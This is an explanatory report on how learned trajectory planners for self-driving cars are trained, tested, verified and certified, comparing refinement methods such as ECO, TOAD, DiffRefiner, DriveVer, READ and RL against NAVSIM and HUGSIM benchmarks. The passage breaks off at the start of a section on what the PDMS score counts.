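# Verifying and certifying learned trajectory planners in self-driving cars

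## What is a learned trajectory planner, and what does it mean to verify or certify one?

A learned trajectory planner is a neural network that outputs where a self-driving car should be over the next few seconds. Its output, the trajectory, is a short list of positions and headings at fixed times, and each timed point is called a waypoint. The network learns its behaviour from data, usually recordings of human driving, whereas older planners followed rules and formulas written by engineers. Roughly, verifying such a planner means producing evidence that it drives acceptably, and certifying it means having a responsible body accept that evidence, both of which are harder than for ordinary software.

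### From camera to wheels

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a truck stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead. If nothing changes, it will hit the truck in four seconds. The car's learned planner is a neural network that receives images from six to eight cameras covering all sides of the car, along with the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists these inputs together with laser scans and written route instructions. The network compresses its inputs into an internal description of the scene, often laid out as a view from above, and its last part turns that description into waypoints. The plan is the set of waypoints (x_i, y_i) for i = 1 to Φ, where (x_i, y_i) is the position the car should reach i time steps from now.

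Suppose the car is to brake steadily and stop 10 metres short of the truck. That takes a deceleration of 2.25 m/s² and nearly seven seconds. A planner that plans four seconds ahead, with a waypoint every half second, puts its first waypoint about 7 metres ahead and its eighth 42 metres ahead, where the car is still moving at 6 m/s. The end of the stop depends on later plans, because the network computes a new trajectory well before the car reaches the end of the old one.

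To follow the planned waypoints, a controller compares the car's actual position with the plan and computes steering, throttle and brake commands, which actuators turn into forces at the wheels. This controller and the vehicle model behind it form the execution interface, where a sound plan can still fail, for instance when wet tyres cannot deliver the braking that the plan assumes. Some networks skip waypoints and output steering and pedal commands directly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that most research has moved to trajectories because software can check them for collisions, road edges and comfort before the car follows them, while a bare steering command is hard to check. It also warns that the choice of controller can hide a planner's weaknesses.

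### Kinds of planner

A rule-based planner has no trained network in it. Engineers write down what makes a trajectory good and what rules it out, and the software searches for the best one left. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide the work into choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre such as following or changing lane, and computing the trajectory itself. The last step is an optimisation problem, which in simplified form reads:

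minimise the sum of the costs J(x_i, u_i) over all steps i, subject to x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) and x_i in Ω_free

Here x_i is the car's state at step i (position, heading, speed), u_i is the steering and acceleration at that step, f is the equation of the car's motion, and Ω_free is the set of collision-free states. For the stopped truck, J might penalize harsh braking and lost progress, while Ω_free excludes the area the truck occupies plus a margin. When the car brakes, an engineer can work out which term caused it. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical planners are readable in this way but depend heavily on hand-made costs, manual tuning and reliable predictions of what other road users will do. For example, the rules may not cover a truck with its hazard lights on that other drivers are already squeezing past.

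A modular learned planner keeps perception, prediction and planning separate and uses a neural network for planning. Other modules detect the truck, predict that it will stay put, and pass the network a description of objects and lanes. The network uses this description to produce a trajectory. If the detector misses the truck, the description won't include it and the planner won't brake for it.

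An end-to-end planner is a single trained system that runs from sensor data to trajectory. Guan and colleagues point out that many of these systems still build maps, object tracks and predictions internally, and that they are end-to-end because training ties those parts to the final plan. This can make it hard to tell which part was at fault when, for example, the car stops too late.

A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a network that already handles images and text. It outputs text about the scene as well as a trajectory. For example, it might output that a truck is blocking the lane and the car should slow down, followed by the waypoints. Some designs use one model for both the text and the trajectory, while others pair a slow language model with a fast planner that computes the path. Hu, Liu and colleagues consider these models more interpretable because of the text.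 Guan and colleagues are more cautious, because a model can write a persuasive explanation and still produce a poor trajectory.

In practice these types mix. According to Hu, Chang and Wang, vehicles in the field often use learning only to choose the manoeuvre and keep a conventional planner underneath as a safeguard.

### How planners learn and how developers test them

Most learned planners use imitation learning. A developer collects pairs of a situation s and the action a that a human driver took in it, then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Training maximises the sum of log π_θ(a | s) over the recordings, where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s. This formula has no term for trucks or collisions, so the network brakes for the truck only because the drivers in the recordings did.

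Imitating recorded drivers has a well-known weakness called drift. The drivers in the recordings mostly began to brake in good time. A network that brakes slightly late soon has the car 35 metres from the truck and still going fast. Careful drivers seldom got into that situation, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. The network's next plan is then less reliable, and the errors compound. Averaging is another problem. If some drivers stopped behind the truck and others went round it, a network that outputs a single compromise path may aim at the truck's rear corner. Developers respond to drift by adding artificially disturbed situations to the training data, and to averaging by having the network output several candidate trajectories or a probability distribution over them.

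In reinforcement learning (RL), the planner drives, typically in a simulator, without a recorded answer to copy. Training adjusts its parameters towards whatever earned a higher reward, usually a driving score that counts things like progress and collisions. This gives the planner practice in recovering from its own mistakes. But it learns from the reward as written, so if the reward gives nothing for leaving a comfortable gap behind the truck, training won't necessarily produce one. Guan and colleagues expect developers to use imitation first and then RL, but caution that the second stage may fit a score's thresholds too closely.

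Developers test learned planners in two main ways. In an open-loop test, they replay a recorded drive and score the trajectory the planner proposes at each moment, often by its distance from the human driver's path. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines these tests as ones where the predictions never feed back into the environment. If the recorded driver went around a truck, a planner that would have stopped safely behind it gets a poor score. A planner that always brakes half a second late may still score well, because the replay puts the car back on the human's path at every step.

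In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planned trajectory and the planner's next inputs reflect the result, so a car that brakes too late hits the vehicle ahead. Most of these tests run in simulation, where unrealistic images and traffic can affect the results. Some tests combine open-loop and closed-loop elements. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a simulator generates the tested car's sensor data but the other vehicles repeat recorded movements, so a car following behind will not brake when the tested car does. A good open-loop result therefore does not imply a good closed-loop result, or vice versa.

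### Verification, validation and certification

*System Verification*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. For the planner in the example, one requirement might be that, for any image in a given set that shows a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead, with the car at no more than 15 m/s, no waypoint comes within 2 metres of that vehicle. Tests can supply evidence that the planner meets this requirement, and sometimes a proof can too. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes how a proof about a network usually works. A program reads the trained weights and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs. If every output within those bounds meets the requirement, then the requirement holds for every image in the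 input range, including images that no camera has ever taken.

SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* describes validation as gaining confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use in the environment where it will operate. For the planner, this includes checking whether the 2-metre requirement is adequate for real roads, where trucks stop half on the verge, just over the crest of a hill, or at night with no lights. A planner could meet the requirement and still endanger the cars behind it by braking hard for every overhead sign. Finding such problems takes trials on real roads, or simulations checked against real roads.

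Certification is a decision by a responsible institution, which examines the evidence and either accepts it for a stated use or refuses. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. For the example planner, an authority might read the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use), watch the car approach a dummy truck on a track, and then approve the vehicle type. The reliability of that approval depends on the quality of the verification and validation behind it.

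### Where the car may drive, and who is driving

All such evidence holds for particular conditions. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a system's operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which it is designed to work. One of its examples is a system designed only for fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. A narrow ODD makes the evidence easier to gather. A planner used only on such freeways does not need to be validated for trucks unloading in a side street, though it does need a way to recognise when the weather is no longer fair.

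The same document sorts driving automation into six levels by how the driving is divided between the human and the system. Level 0 has no sustained automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while a human driver supervises throughout. SAE International groups these two levels as driver support. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something fails or the car leaves its ODD, and a Level 5 system has no restricted ODD. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is driving or standing by to take over.

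The levels describe the roles the designers intended, not how well the system drives. Engineers could install the same network in a Level 2 family car and a driverless taxi. If the network plans too late for the stopped truck, the family car's driver will normally brake, but the taxi will crash unless another part of the system intervenes. A long record of safe supervised driving therefore reflects the planner and the driver together, and is fairly weak evidence about the planner alone.

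### Why methods for ordinary software fit badly

ISO 26262, the car industry's baseline standard for functional safety, deals with hazards from malfunctioning parts. For software, it requires written safety requirements, verification of each unit, and tests of the units together and in the finished hardware (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). This process suits code that people write. If the car is required to brake when the gap falls below its stopping distance, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the two and test it.

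A learned planner has no such line. It has millions of numerical weights, and its closest equivalent to a specification is its training data and the formula that training maximised. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that many of the techniques the standard mandates assume code in an imperative language, which spells out instructions step by step. It recommended that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components and not end to end. Much of the research since then has moved towards end-to-end learning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) was more accommodating and adapted the software part of the standard requirement by requirement, adding new ones where it found gaps.

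There are also far too many possible inputs to test. Six colour cameras at 1600 by 900 pixels produce about 26 million numbers per frame, so even a very large test programme covers only a tiny share of the possible images. With hand-written code, a tester can often argue that one case stands for a whole class, because the code handles every case in that class the same way. A tester can't assume this of a network, where a small change in glare or in the colour of the trailer could change the plan.

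Retraining also complicates verification. Suppose the planner brakes late for white trailers, and the developer adds a thousand recordings of white trailers to the training data. Retraining can alter every weight in the network, which can unintentionally change how the car behaves at pedestrian crossings. Strictly, the earlier tests and proofs apply only to the network as it was before retraining.

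Newer standards address part of this. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and a working computer together miss a truck. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components, but *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that it sets objectives and process requirements without prescribing how to meet them. It therefore gives manufacturers much less guidance on what evidence would be sufficient than on what they need to argue.

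The difficulty is sharpest when someone reports an improvement. Say a developer adds trajectory refinement, a step that changes the planner's first plan to improve it before the car follows it, and the driving score goes up. Anyone who has to judge the claim then faces four questions:

- What does the measured gain show about safety or comfort, beyond the test that produced it?
- What process inside the system brought it about, and can people inspect that process or fairly call it reasoning?
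- Does it lower the risk of a crash on real roads?
- Can an authority approve a vehicle that depends on it?

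## How is a planned trajectory refined?

Developers refine trajectories in five main ways. Geometric smoothing reshapes a plan with a formula. Search tries many variations of a plan, rates them with a model called a scorer, and keeps the highest-rated ones. In coarse-to-fine generation, one network draws rough plans and another redraws them. Learned evaluators and risk fields shift a plan slightly in a direction learned from data. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the planner's weights before the car drives so that its first plan scores higher, but it doesn't correct plans during driving.

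Researchers report most of their results on two benchmarks. NAVSIM gives the planner a moment from a recorded drive and simulates the car following the resulting plan for four seconds, while other traffic repeats its recorded movements. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the simulator outputs 41 states of the car, a tenth of a second apart. NAVSIM uses these states to compute a score between 0 and 100 that combines collisions, road departures, progress, comfort and other terms. The score is called PDMS in the first version and EPDMS in the extended one. HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator that renders photorealistic images of real streets. Its HD-Score combines the share of the route the car completes with a rating of every step for collisions, road departures, time to collision and comfort.

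### Smoothing the path: ECO

Imitation learning pulls each waypoint towards the human driver's path but doesn't check whether a car can follow the waypoints as a whole. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) examined VaVAM, a planner that builds on a video-generating network. On one set of HUGSIM scenes, 44% of its waypoints broke at least one limit on acceleration, jerk (how fast acceleration changes) or turning. Most violations lay in the middle of the plan. Overlaps between the car's planned outline and other road users also peaked there, rising from 1.2% of first waypoints to 8.2% of waypoints 2.5 seconds ahead, then falling to 3.5% of endpoints.

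Since the endpoint seemed comparatively reliable, their method, Endpoint-Constrained Optimization (ECO), keeps it and reshapes what comes before. ECO sits between the planner and the controller. It puts the car's current pose (position and heading) and its two previous poses in front of the planned waypoints, so that the new path has to join on to what the car has just done. It holds those poses and the last waypoint fixed and moves the other waypoints to minimise

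3·S + 8·C + 0.05·D

- S is the smoothness term, the sum of |p_(i+2) − 2p_(i+1) + p_i|² over every three consecutive positions p, plus the same sum for headings. For positions, it is zero when the car covers the same distance in the same direction at every step.
- C is the turn penalty, the sum of (|c_i| − 0.5)² over all points where |c_i| is above 0.5 m². Here c_i is the cross product of the path segments before and after point i, which in size is twice the area of the triangle that the three points form. Gentle bends cost nothing. ECO also skips the penalty where a segment is shorter than 10 centimetres, because a nearly stationary car gives unstable values.
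- D is the deviation term, the sum of |x_i − x_i⁽⁰⁾|², where x_i is the new waypoint and x_i⁽⁰⁾ the original one.

An ordinary numerical optimiser solves this in about 21 milliseconds on a standard processor.

For example, take a car that has been driving straight at 10 m/s, with a waypoint every half second. The plan moves the car 0.6 metres to the left over 20 metres, but zigzags on the way:

| Distance ahead | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m (fixed) |
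|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned offset to the left | 0.50 m | 0.10 m | 0.70 m | 0.60 m |
| Offset after ECO's formula | 0.08 m | 0.22 m | 0.40 m | 0.60 m |

In the original plan, the car moves 0.4 metres to the right between the first two waypoints and 0.6 metres to the left between the next two. That change of 1.0 metre within half a second corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 4 m/s². After smoothing, the largest such change is 0.08 metres, or about 0.3 m/s². The position-dependent part of the objective falls from about 402, nearly all of it turn penalty, to 0.05. The deviation weight is so small that it barely limits how far the waypoints move, and the first one moves by 0.42 metres.

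The formula has no term for anything outside the car. If a cyclist were standing 15 metres ahead and 0.4 metres to the left, ECO would return the same numbers, and the smoothed path would run through the cyclist.

Zhang and colleagues tested ECO on six planners in two closed-loop simulators, HUGSIM and NVIDIA's AlpaSim, and every planner's total score went up. VaVAM gained the most, rising from 18.1 to 31.0 on HUGSIM's 185 test scenes. Its average gain was 12.9 points, but the median was only 3.3. Its score rose by 36.2 points on easy scenes and 16.1 on medium ones, but by only 1.2 on hard scenes and 2.7 on extreme ones. The hard and extreme scenes contain aggressive drivers, some of whom try to cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such scenes may need a completely different endpoint, which ECO can't supply.

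The components of the HUGSIM score show where the gains came from. In every column a higher number is better:

| Planner | Total score | Comfort | No collision | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 18.1 → 31.0 | 14 → 97 | 52 → 54 | 40.9 → 45.2 |
| UniAD | 26.8 → 32.4 | 72 → 100 | 69 → 72 | 36.7 → 39.8 |
| LTF | 17.9 → 20.7 | 100 → 100 | 44 → 38 | 31.6 → 33.2 |
| VAD | 15.7 → 17.4 | 100 → 100 | 55 → 52 | 26.6 → 29.4 |
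| DrivoR | 34.6 → 36.2 | 97 → 96 | 63 → 62 | 44.0 → 46.0 |

The components interact, so nobody can divide VaVAM's 12.9-point gain exactly between them, but its comfort rating rose by 83 points and its no-collision rating by two. LTF, VAD and DrivoR already had near-perfect comfort ratings. All three completed more of the route and scored higher in total, while their no-collision ratings fell. For VAD and DrivoR, the total rose by less than twice the spread between repeated runs. On HUGSIM, ECO made uncomfortable planners comfortable, but there is little sign that it reduced collisions across planners in general.

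ECO did better in AlpaSim. AlpaSim's score doesn't include comfort, but VaVAM's still rose from 11.0 to 24.5. Its at-fault collision rate fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, though it left the road slightly more often. The sixth planner, DiffusionDrive, improved on every measure, with at-fault collisions down from 9.3% to 5.5%. A likely reason for these gains is that a smooth plan is easier to follow. When Zhang and colleagues replayed HUGSIM's controller on 1,500 pairs of plans, the share of steps at which the steering hit its speed limit fell from 20.1% to 12.9%.

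Simpler smoothers that keep the same history and endpoint fixed also raise VaVAM's score, but by less than ECO does. On a subset of HUGSIM scenes, VaVAM scored 23.1 alone and 39.6 with ECO. A three-point moving average, which replaces each waypoint with the mean of itself and its neighbours, achieved about half of ECO's gain, reaching 31.7. A spline reached 28.9, and an optimiser with a model of the car's motion reached 34.8. Letting ECO move the endpoint cut its own score to 34.4, so keeping the endpoint fixed matters about as much as the choice among the better smoothers.

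ECO does not account for other agents and cannot add a stop that the planner left out, so Zhang and colleagues say a separate safety layer may still be necessary. For example, if the planned endpoint lies inside a stopped truck, ECO produces a smooth path into the truck.

### Searching for a higher score: TOAD

Many planners output a set of candidate trajectories and use a scorer to pick one. If all the candidates are poor, the scorer can only pick a poor one. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOAD, a method that uses the scorer to look for trajectories outside the set.

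TOAD varies the car's controls rather than moving waypoints directly, because random shifts to the waypoints would give jagged paths that no car could drive. The controls are an acceleration and a rate of turn for each time step. A kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations that treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, converts them into a trajectory. The model also runs backwards, from a trajectory to the controls that would produce it.

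The search itself is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for finding good solutions by repeated sampling:

1. Convert the planner's chosen trajectory into controls. Eight waypoints give sixteen numbers.
2. Draw 64 random variations from a bell curve centred on those numbers. Its starting width is half the spread among the planner's own candidates, so the search looks further afield where the planner's candidates disagree.
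3. Run every variation through the bicycle model and compute its value J.
4. Keep the eight best, then move the centre of the bell curve to their average and set its width to their spread.
5. Repeat from step 2, five times in all for most planners. Planners that choose from a large fixed list of trajectories get 100 rounds.
6. Convert the final centre into a trajectory, compare it with the planner's original, and return whichever rates higher on the scorer's mark minus the comfort penalty.

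The value of a set of controls u is

J(u) = S(τ) − 0.5·‖u − u_base‖² − 0.05·C_comf(u)

where τ is the trajectory that u produces and S(τ) is the scorer's mark. The middle term penalises distance from the original controls u_base. The last one penalises breaches of the usual limits on acceleration, jerk and turning.

Suppose the plan for the stopped truck has the car braking at 1.8 m/s² from 15 m/s. The car would need 62.5 metres to stop, but the truck is 60 metres away. The 64 variations brake a little harder or more gently at each step. If the scorer rates harder braking higher, the best eight might average 1.9 m/s², and the next 64 variations would be spread around that average. After a few rounds, the car would stop in time. Unlike ECO, TOAD can therefore respond to the truck, provided the scorer rates the variations correctly.

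#### Results on seven planners

Xu and colleagues attached the same scorer, taken from the planner DrivoR, to seven planners without retraining any of them. Every score rose:

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Progress, original EPDMS scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 91.7 → 93.4 | 34.7 → 49.8 | 82.0 → 75.6 |
| RAP-DINO | 93.8 → 94.1 | 39.6 → 49.0 | 83.9 → 80.3 |
| Hydra-MDP | 90.9 → 91.7 | 40.9 → 49.7 | 82.7 → 78.0 |
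| GTRS-A | 90.4 → 90.9 | 45.4 → 51.7 | 76.2 → 74.6 |
| ZTRS | 86.9 → 89.0 | 48.1 → 49.2 | 66.7 → 71.0 |
| DrivoR | 94.6 → 94.7 | 54.6 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 74.6 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 92.2 | not tested | not tested |

In the EPDMS scenes, which are harder than the PDMS ones, TOAD mostly improves safety but reduces progress. iPad's no-collision rating in the synthetic follow-up scenes rose from 83.6 to 93.0, while its progress fell in both the original and the follow-up scenes. Only ZTRS, the slowest planner, made more progress with TOAD. Lane keeping in the original scenes got worse for all six planners, most of all for Hydra-MDP, whose score dropped from 95.8 to 89.1.

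The search accounts for only part of iPad's large gain. When Xu and colleagues used DrivoR's scorer only to reselect from iPad's own candidates, EPDMS rose to 45.6, and the search added the remaining 4.2 points. With Hydra-MDP, reselecting lowered the score from 40.9 to 37.3, whereas the search raised it to 49.7. Smoothing the plan with the bicycle model barely helped any planner, so TOAD's gains have a different source from ECO's.

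Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran TOAD on six planners in *DriveTTO*. Their results broadly agree with the original ones. iPad's score rose from 36.84 to 50.61, but DrivoR gained only 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 originally.

In HUGSIM, TOAD raised DrivoR's total score on three of four groups of scenes. The clearest gain was on nuScenes scenes, from 39.7 to 49.9. No-collision ratings improved in all four groups, but route completion fell in three. On Waymo scenes, it fell enough to lower the total score from 44.2 to 42.8. Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as more cautious driving, which is consistent with the results.

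#### Why most scorers fail when searched

Step 6 ensures that the returned plan never rates below the original when judged by the scorer's mark and the comfort penalty, but its true score can still be lower. For the three planners they analysed, Xu and colleagues found that TOAD's plan scored lower than the original in 21% to 35% of the harder scenes, and more than 10 points lower in 5% to 17%. Most losses were small dips in progress. The serious ones came mainly from sideways moves near hard edges in narrow corridors, and from close following or crossing traffic.

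With other scorers, the method made the planners perform worse. Searching with GTRS-A's scorer lowered iPad's score from 34.7 to 23.9 and DrivoR's from 54.6 to 24.7. Searching with the scorer from another planner, SparseDriveV2, lowered DrivoR's score to 40.1. Both scorers were trained only on a fixed list of precomputed trajectories, so they were never corrected on the other trajectories that a search soon reaches.

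A search also tends to select trajectories that the scorer overrates. If 64 trajectories all deserve a score of 50 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the highest score will typically be in the low 70s, although that trajectory is no better than the rest. Each round of the search then moves towards the overrated trajectories. Rao and colleagues saw the same effect when they enlarged the pool of candidates for six planners. The best trajectory in the pool improved, but the one that a single scorer picked got worse.

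Xu and colleagues suspect that DrivoR's scorer remains reliable because it trained on trajectories that a network generated freely, so it had to rate many shapes. iPad's results, however, peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Removing the penalty for straying from the original controls lowered both iPad's and DrivoR's results by more than four points in the tuning scenes. For the weaker scorers, they tried two safeguards: stopping early when the scorer's confidence drops, and accepting a new plan only if the planner's own scorer also rates it higher. These returned DrivoR to 54.2 and 54.8, about the same as without search. Another remedy is to train the scorer on a wider range of trajectories. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) does this with purpose-built trajectories instead of a planner's own outputs.

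DriveTTO, the method of Rao and colleagues, accepts its later changes only when two scorers from different planners both predict a gain. Even a small change can ruin a good plan. In one scene, two requested endpoints 5 centimetres apart led to paths with PDMS of 100 and 0. On the standard NAVSIM test, the search raised the scores of about half of the plans that had scored zero. The overall share of zero scores fell only from 1.63% to 1.13%, because the search also reduced some acceptable plans to zero. These averages imply new failures in roughly one scene in 300.

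### Redrawing rough plans: DiffRefiner

ECO and TOAD can be added to a finished planner. *DiffRefiner* (Yin, Ju and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the refinement into the planner and trains both stages together.

DiffRefiner starts from 20 anchors, which are typical trajectories that its developers found by grouping recorded drives. It uses the camera images to compute a view of the scene from above that marks the road surface, vehicles and pedestrians. A first network then predicts an offset for each anchor, and adding the offset to the anchor gives a rough plan suited to the scene. For example, one anchor might become a plan to stop behind a truck and another a plan to pass it.

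A second network, the refiner, redraws all 20 rough plans. It is a diffusion model, a type of network trained to remove noise from examples. During training, the developers add random noise to the rough plans, and the refiner learns to recover trajectories close to what the human driver did. In the car, it receives the rough plans without added noise and corrects their faults much as it would remove noise. It compares each plan with the drivable area, then with the vehicles and pedestrians, and outputs a corrected trajectory with a confidence value. The car follows the trajectory with the highest confidence.

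As in other imitation learning, the training objective has no collision term, so other road users affect the plan through the refiner's scene input and the human driving examples it learns from.

Adding the refiner raised EPDMS from 85.0 to 86.2. Most of that gain came from training the refiner and the first network together, which improved the first network's rough plans. When Yin and colleagues trained both networks but used only the rough plans, the score was already 85.8. Using the refiner to redraw those plans added the remaining 0.4 points. Repeating the denoising step barely changed the score, which was 86.20 after one step, 86.22 after two and 86.17 after five.

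The benefit was larger in closed-loop tests, where the two stages together completed 78.2% of routes without a violation, compared with 65.5% for the better stage alone. The failures Yin and colleagues report involve more than the fine shape of a path. In one, the car turned left across the path of a truck, braked too late and hit it. In another, it drove into a roadside obstacle at night because the system hadn't perceived the details well enough. A refiner that uses the same view of the scene as the first network can't correct for details missing from that view.

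### Nudging a plan: DriveVer and READ

He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVer*, describe a small add-on network that takes a finished plan along with camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and the navigation command. It has two outputs. One is a confidence p between 0 and 1 that the plan needs correcting. The other is a direction û, which says how to shift every waypoint. If p is above 0.75, the new plan is

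τ_refined = τ_init + 0.5·û

and otherwise the plan stays as it is. He and colleagues trained the confidence output on plans with known driving scores. The target was 0 for plans that beat the human average of 94.8 and 1 for all others. They trained the direction output to point from each plan towards the path that the human driver took.

The direction vector has length one across all waypoints together, so the correction is always small. If it is spread evenly over the positions of eight waypoints, each moves by about 18 centimetres. This may be enough to give a parked car more room, but it can't turn a plan to keep driving into a plan to stop.

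DriveVer's gains on NAVSIM were also small. DiffusionDrive rose from 88.1 to 89.0 PDMS, AdaThinkDrive from 90.3 to 90.9, ELF-VLA from 91.0 to 91.5 and DrivoR from 93.7 to 93.8. He et al. present DriveVer as a safety verifier, yet for all four planners the time-to-collision rating fell slightly while progress rose. AdaThinkDrive's progress went from 84.4 to 87.3 and its time-to-collision rating from 95.2 to 94.5, so the extra points came mostly from getting further along the road. The confidence output does prevent some harm, because correcting every plan regardless of confidence lowered DrivoR's score from 93.7 to 93.5.

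A risk field makes the reason for a correction easier to see. *READ* (Liu, Tian et al., 2026) trains a network to map the risk R(x, y, t) ahead of the car in eight time slices covering four seconds. The map is a sum of smooth bumps, one per square metre, and the network sets their heights and widths. Because the map is smooth, a program can calculate which way the risk falls from any point.

Nobody can label the true risk of every square metre, so five partial rules guide the training of the risk map. Risk should be high off the road and wherever another road user is about to be. It should be low along the path the human driver took, and low overall unless there is evidence for it. The fifth rule compares the human's path with where the car would have gone at constant velocity. If the human braked for a truck, the two paths separate, and the rule raises the risk along the constant-velocity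 path. Liu and colleagues give this rule less weight in turns, where people leave the straight path for reasons other than danger.

READ first averages the risk along the planned trajectory. If the average exceeds a threshold, an optimiser moves the waypoints towards lower risk on the map, with extra terms that keep the path smooth, moving forward and close to the original. This raised TransFuser's PDMS from 84.14 to 84.75 and DiffusionDrive's from 88.08 to 88.43. Using the map as an additional training target, without correcting any plans afterwards, gave similar or larger gains, such as from 89.1 to 90.0 for a planner based on Drive-JEPA.

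READ's objective explicitly includes other road users, which makes its corrections easier to inspect than DriveVer's. Liu and colleagues say they do not treat the risk values in the map as calibrated collision probabilities or as a guarantee of safety, so a value of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of a crash.

### Building the improvement into the weights

*SilentWAM* (2026), for example, applies RL after imitation learning. The planner outputs one trajectory for a recorded scene. The training program then makes a group of variations, each by multiplying all forward distances by one random factor and all sideways distances by another. A forward factor of 0.95 turns a plan that covers 42 metres in four seconds into one that covers about 40, so the car brakes a little harder. Scaling the whole plan at once keeps it smooth.

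The program then computes each variation's PDMS and compares it with the average of the group:

A = −1 if the variation causes an at-fault collision, and otherwise A = max(z, 0), with z = (r − r̄) / (s + 0.05)

Here r is the variation's score, and r̄ and s are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose four variations score 95, 90, 80 and 0, and the last hits the truck. The mean is 66, so the first three get positive values, with the largest for the 95. The colliding one gets −1. Training adjusts the weights to move the planner's output towards variations with positive values and away from those that collide. After training on many scenes, the planner brakes harder in similar situations without any search in the car.

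Further training can go wrong if the planner drifts too far from what it learned by imitation. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) compares 15 plans per scene, limits how much one update can change the planner, and penalizes the planner for moving away from a reference version. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps imitation in the reward but gives it a weight of only 0.1, against 0.5 to 1.0 for other terms, to put safety ahead of human style.

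Developers also combine RL with the other kinds of refinement. *ReflectDrive-2* (2026) uses PDMS as the reward for a planner that edits its own plans. *FeaXDrive* (2026) trains the denoising steps of a diffusion planner with a reward that depends partly on whether a car could drive the planned curves.

In these examples, the reward depends on a single plan of a few seconds. Other systems let the planner keep driving, so its earlier actions affect its later rewards. *AXE* (2026) trains a planner first by imitation and then in AlpaSim, where the reward at each step is route completion multiplied by how well the car keeps its lateral position, minus penalties. A collision or road departure ends the episode, so the planner also loses any reward it could have earned afterward. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner, DriveRL, whose training experience came entirely from simulated driving, starting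 from 922,703 recorded scenes. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

RL can change more than the other kinds of refinement, including when the car stops and which way it goes. This makes the result harder to check. A developer can compare a plan before and after ECO, but RL changes the planner's behaviour everywhere at once and leaves no original plan in the car to compare with. Developers may also have to make up for gaps in the reward. In *SilentWAM*, the score carried little information about whether the sampled plans kept the car's corners on the road, so the developers added a short extra round of imitation with a penalty for corners that left it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several planners before and after RL and found that higher scores often came with more jagged plans.

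### The kinds compared

The flaws a method can repair depend largely on whether its objective accounts for other road users. DriveVer and READ differ on this point, so the table lists them separately.

| Kind | What changes | What it optimises | Do other road users enter the objective? | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric smoothing (ECO) | Waypoints between the current pose and the endpoint | Smoothness, gentle turns, closeness to the original plan | No | A wrong endpoint, a missing stop, a smooth path into another car |
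| Search against a scorer (TOAD) | Acceleration and rate of turn at each step | The scorer's mark, minus penalties for discomfort and for straying from the original | Yes, through the scorer | Errors in the scorer, and plans that need a very different manoeuvre |
| Coarse-to-fine generation (DiffRefiner) | All 20 rough plans | Closeness to the human path, during training | Indirectly, through scene information and human behaviour | Objects that perception missed, and situations in which the human examples give little guidance |
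| Learned evaluator (DriveVer) | All waypoints, by a small fixed amount | Direction towards the human path, during training | Indirectly, through camera images and the scores used in training | Anything that needs a large change, such as an added stop |
| Risk field (READ) | Waypoints and headings of plans above a risk threshold | Low average risk, smoothness, progress, closeness to the original plan | Yes, through the risk map | Hazards missing from the map, and plans whose average risk stays below the threshold |
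| RL | The planner's weights | The reward, usually a driving score | Yes, through collision and time-to-collision terms | Faults that the reward does not measure, and errors on the road after training ends |

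## Does a higher benchmark score mean safer or more comfortable driving?

A higher benchmark score does not by itself mean safer or more comfortable driving. It shows that a planner did better on the things the score counts, in the chosen scenes, with the test's own controller moving the car. NAVSIM scores agree fairly well with those from some other simulators when researchers compare planners of very different quality. But NAVSIM's PDMS has no penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road, and its comfort test passes almost every plan. Changing the controller also turned one planner's clear gain into a much larger loss.

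### What PDMS counts

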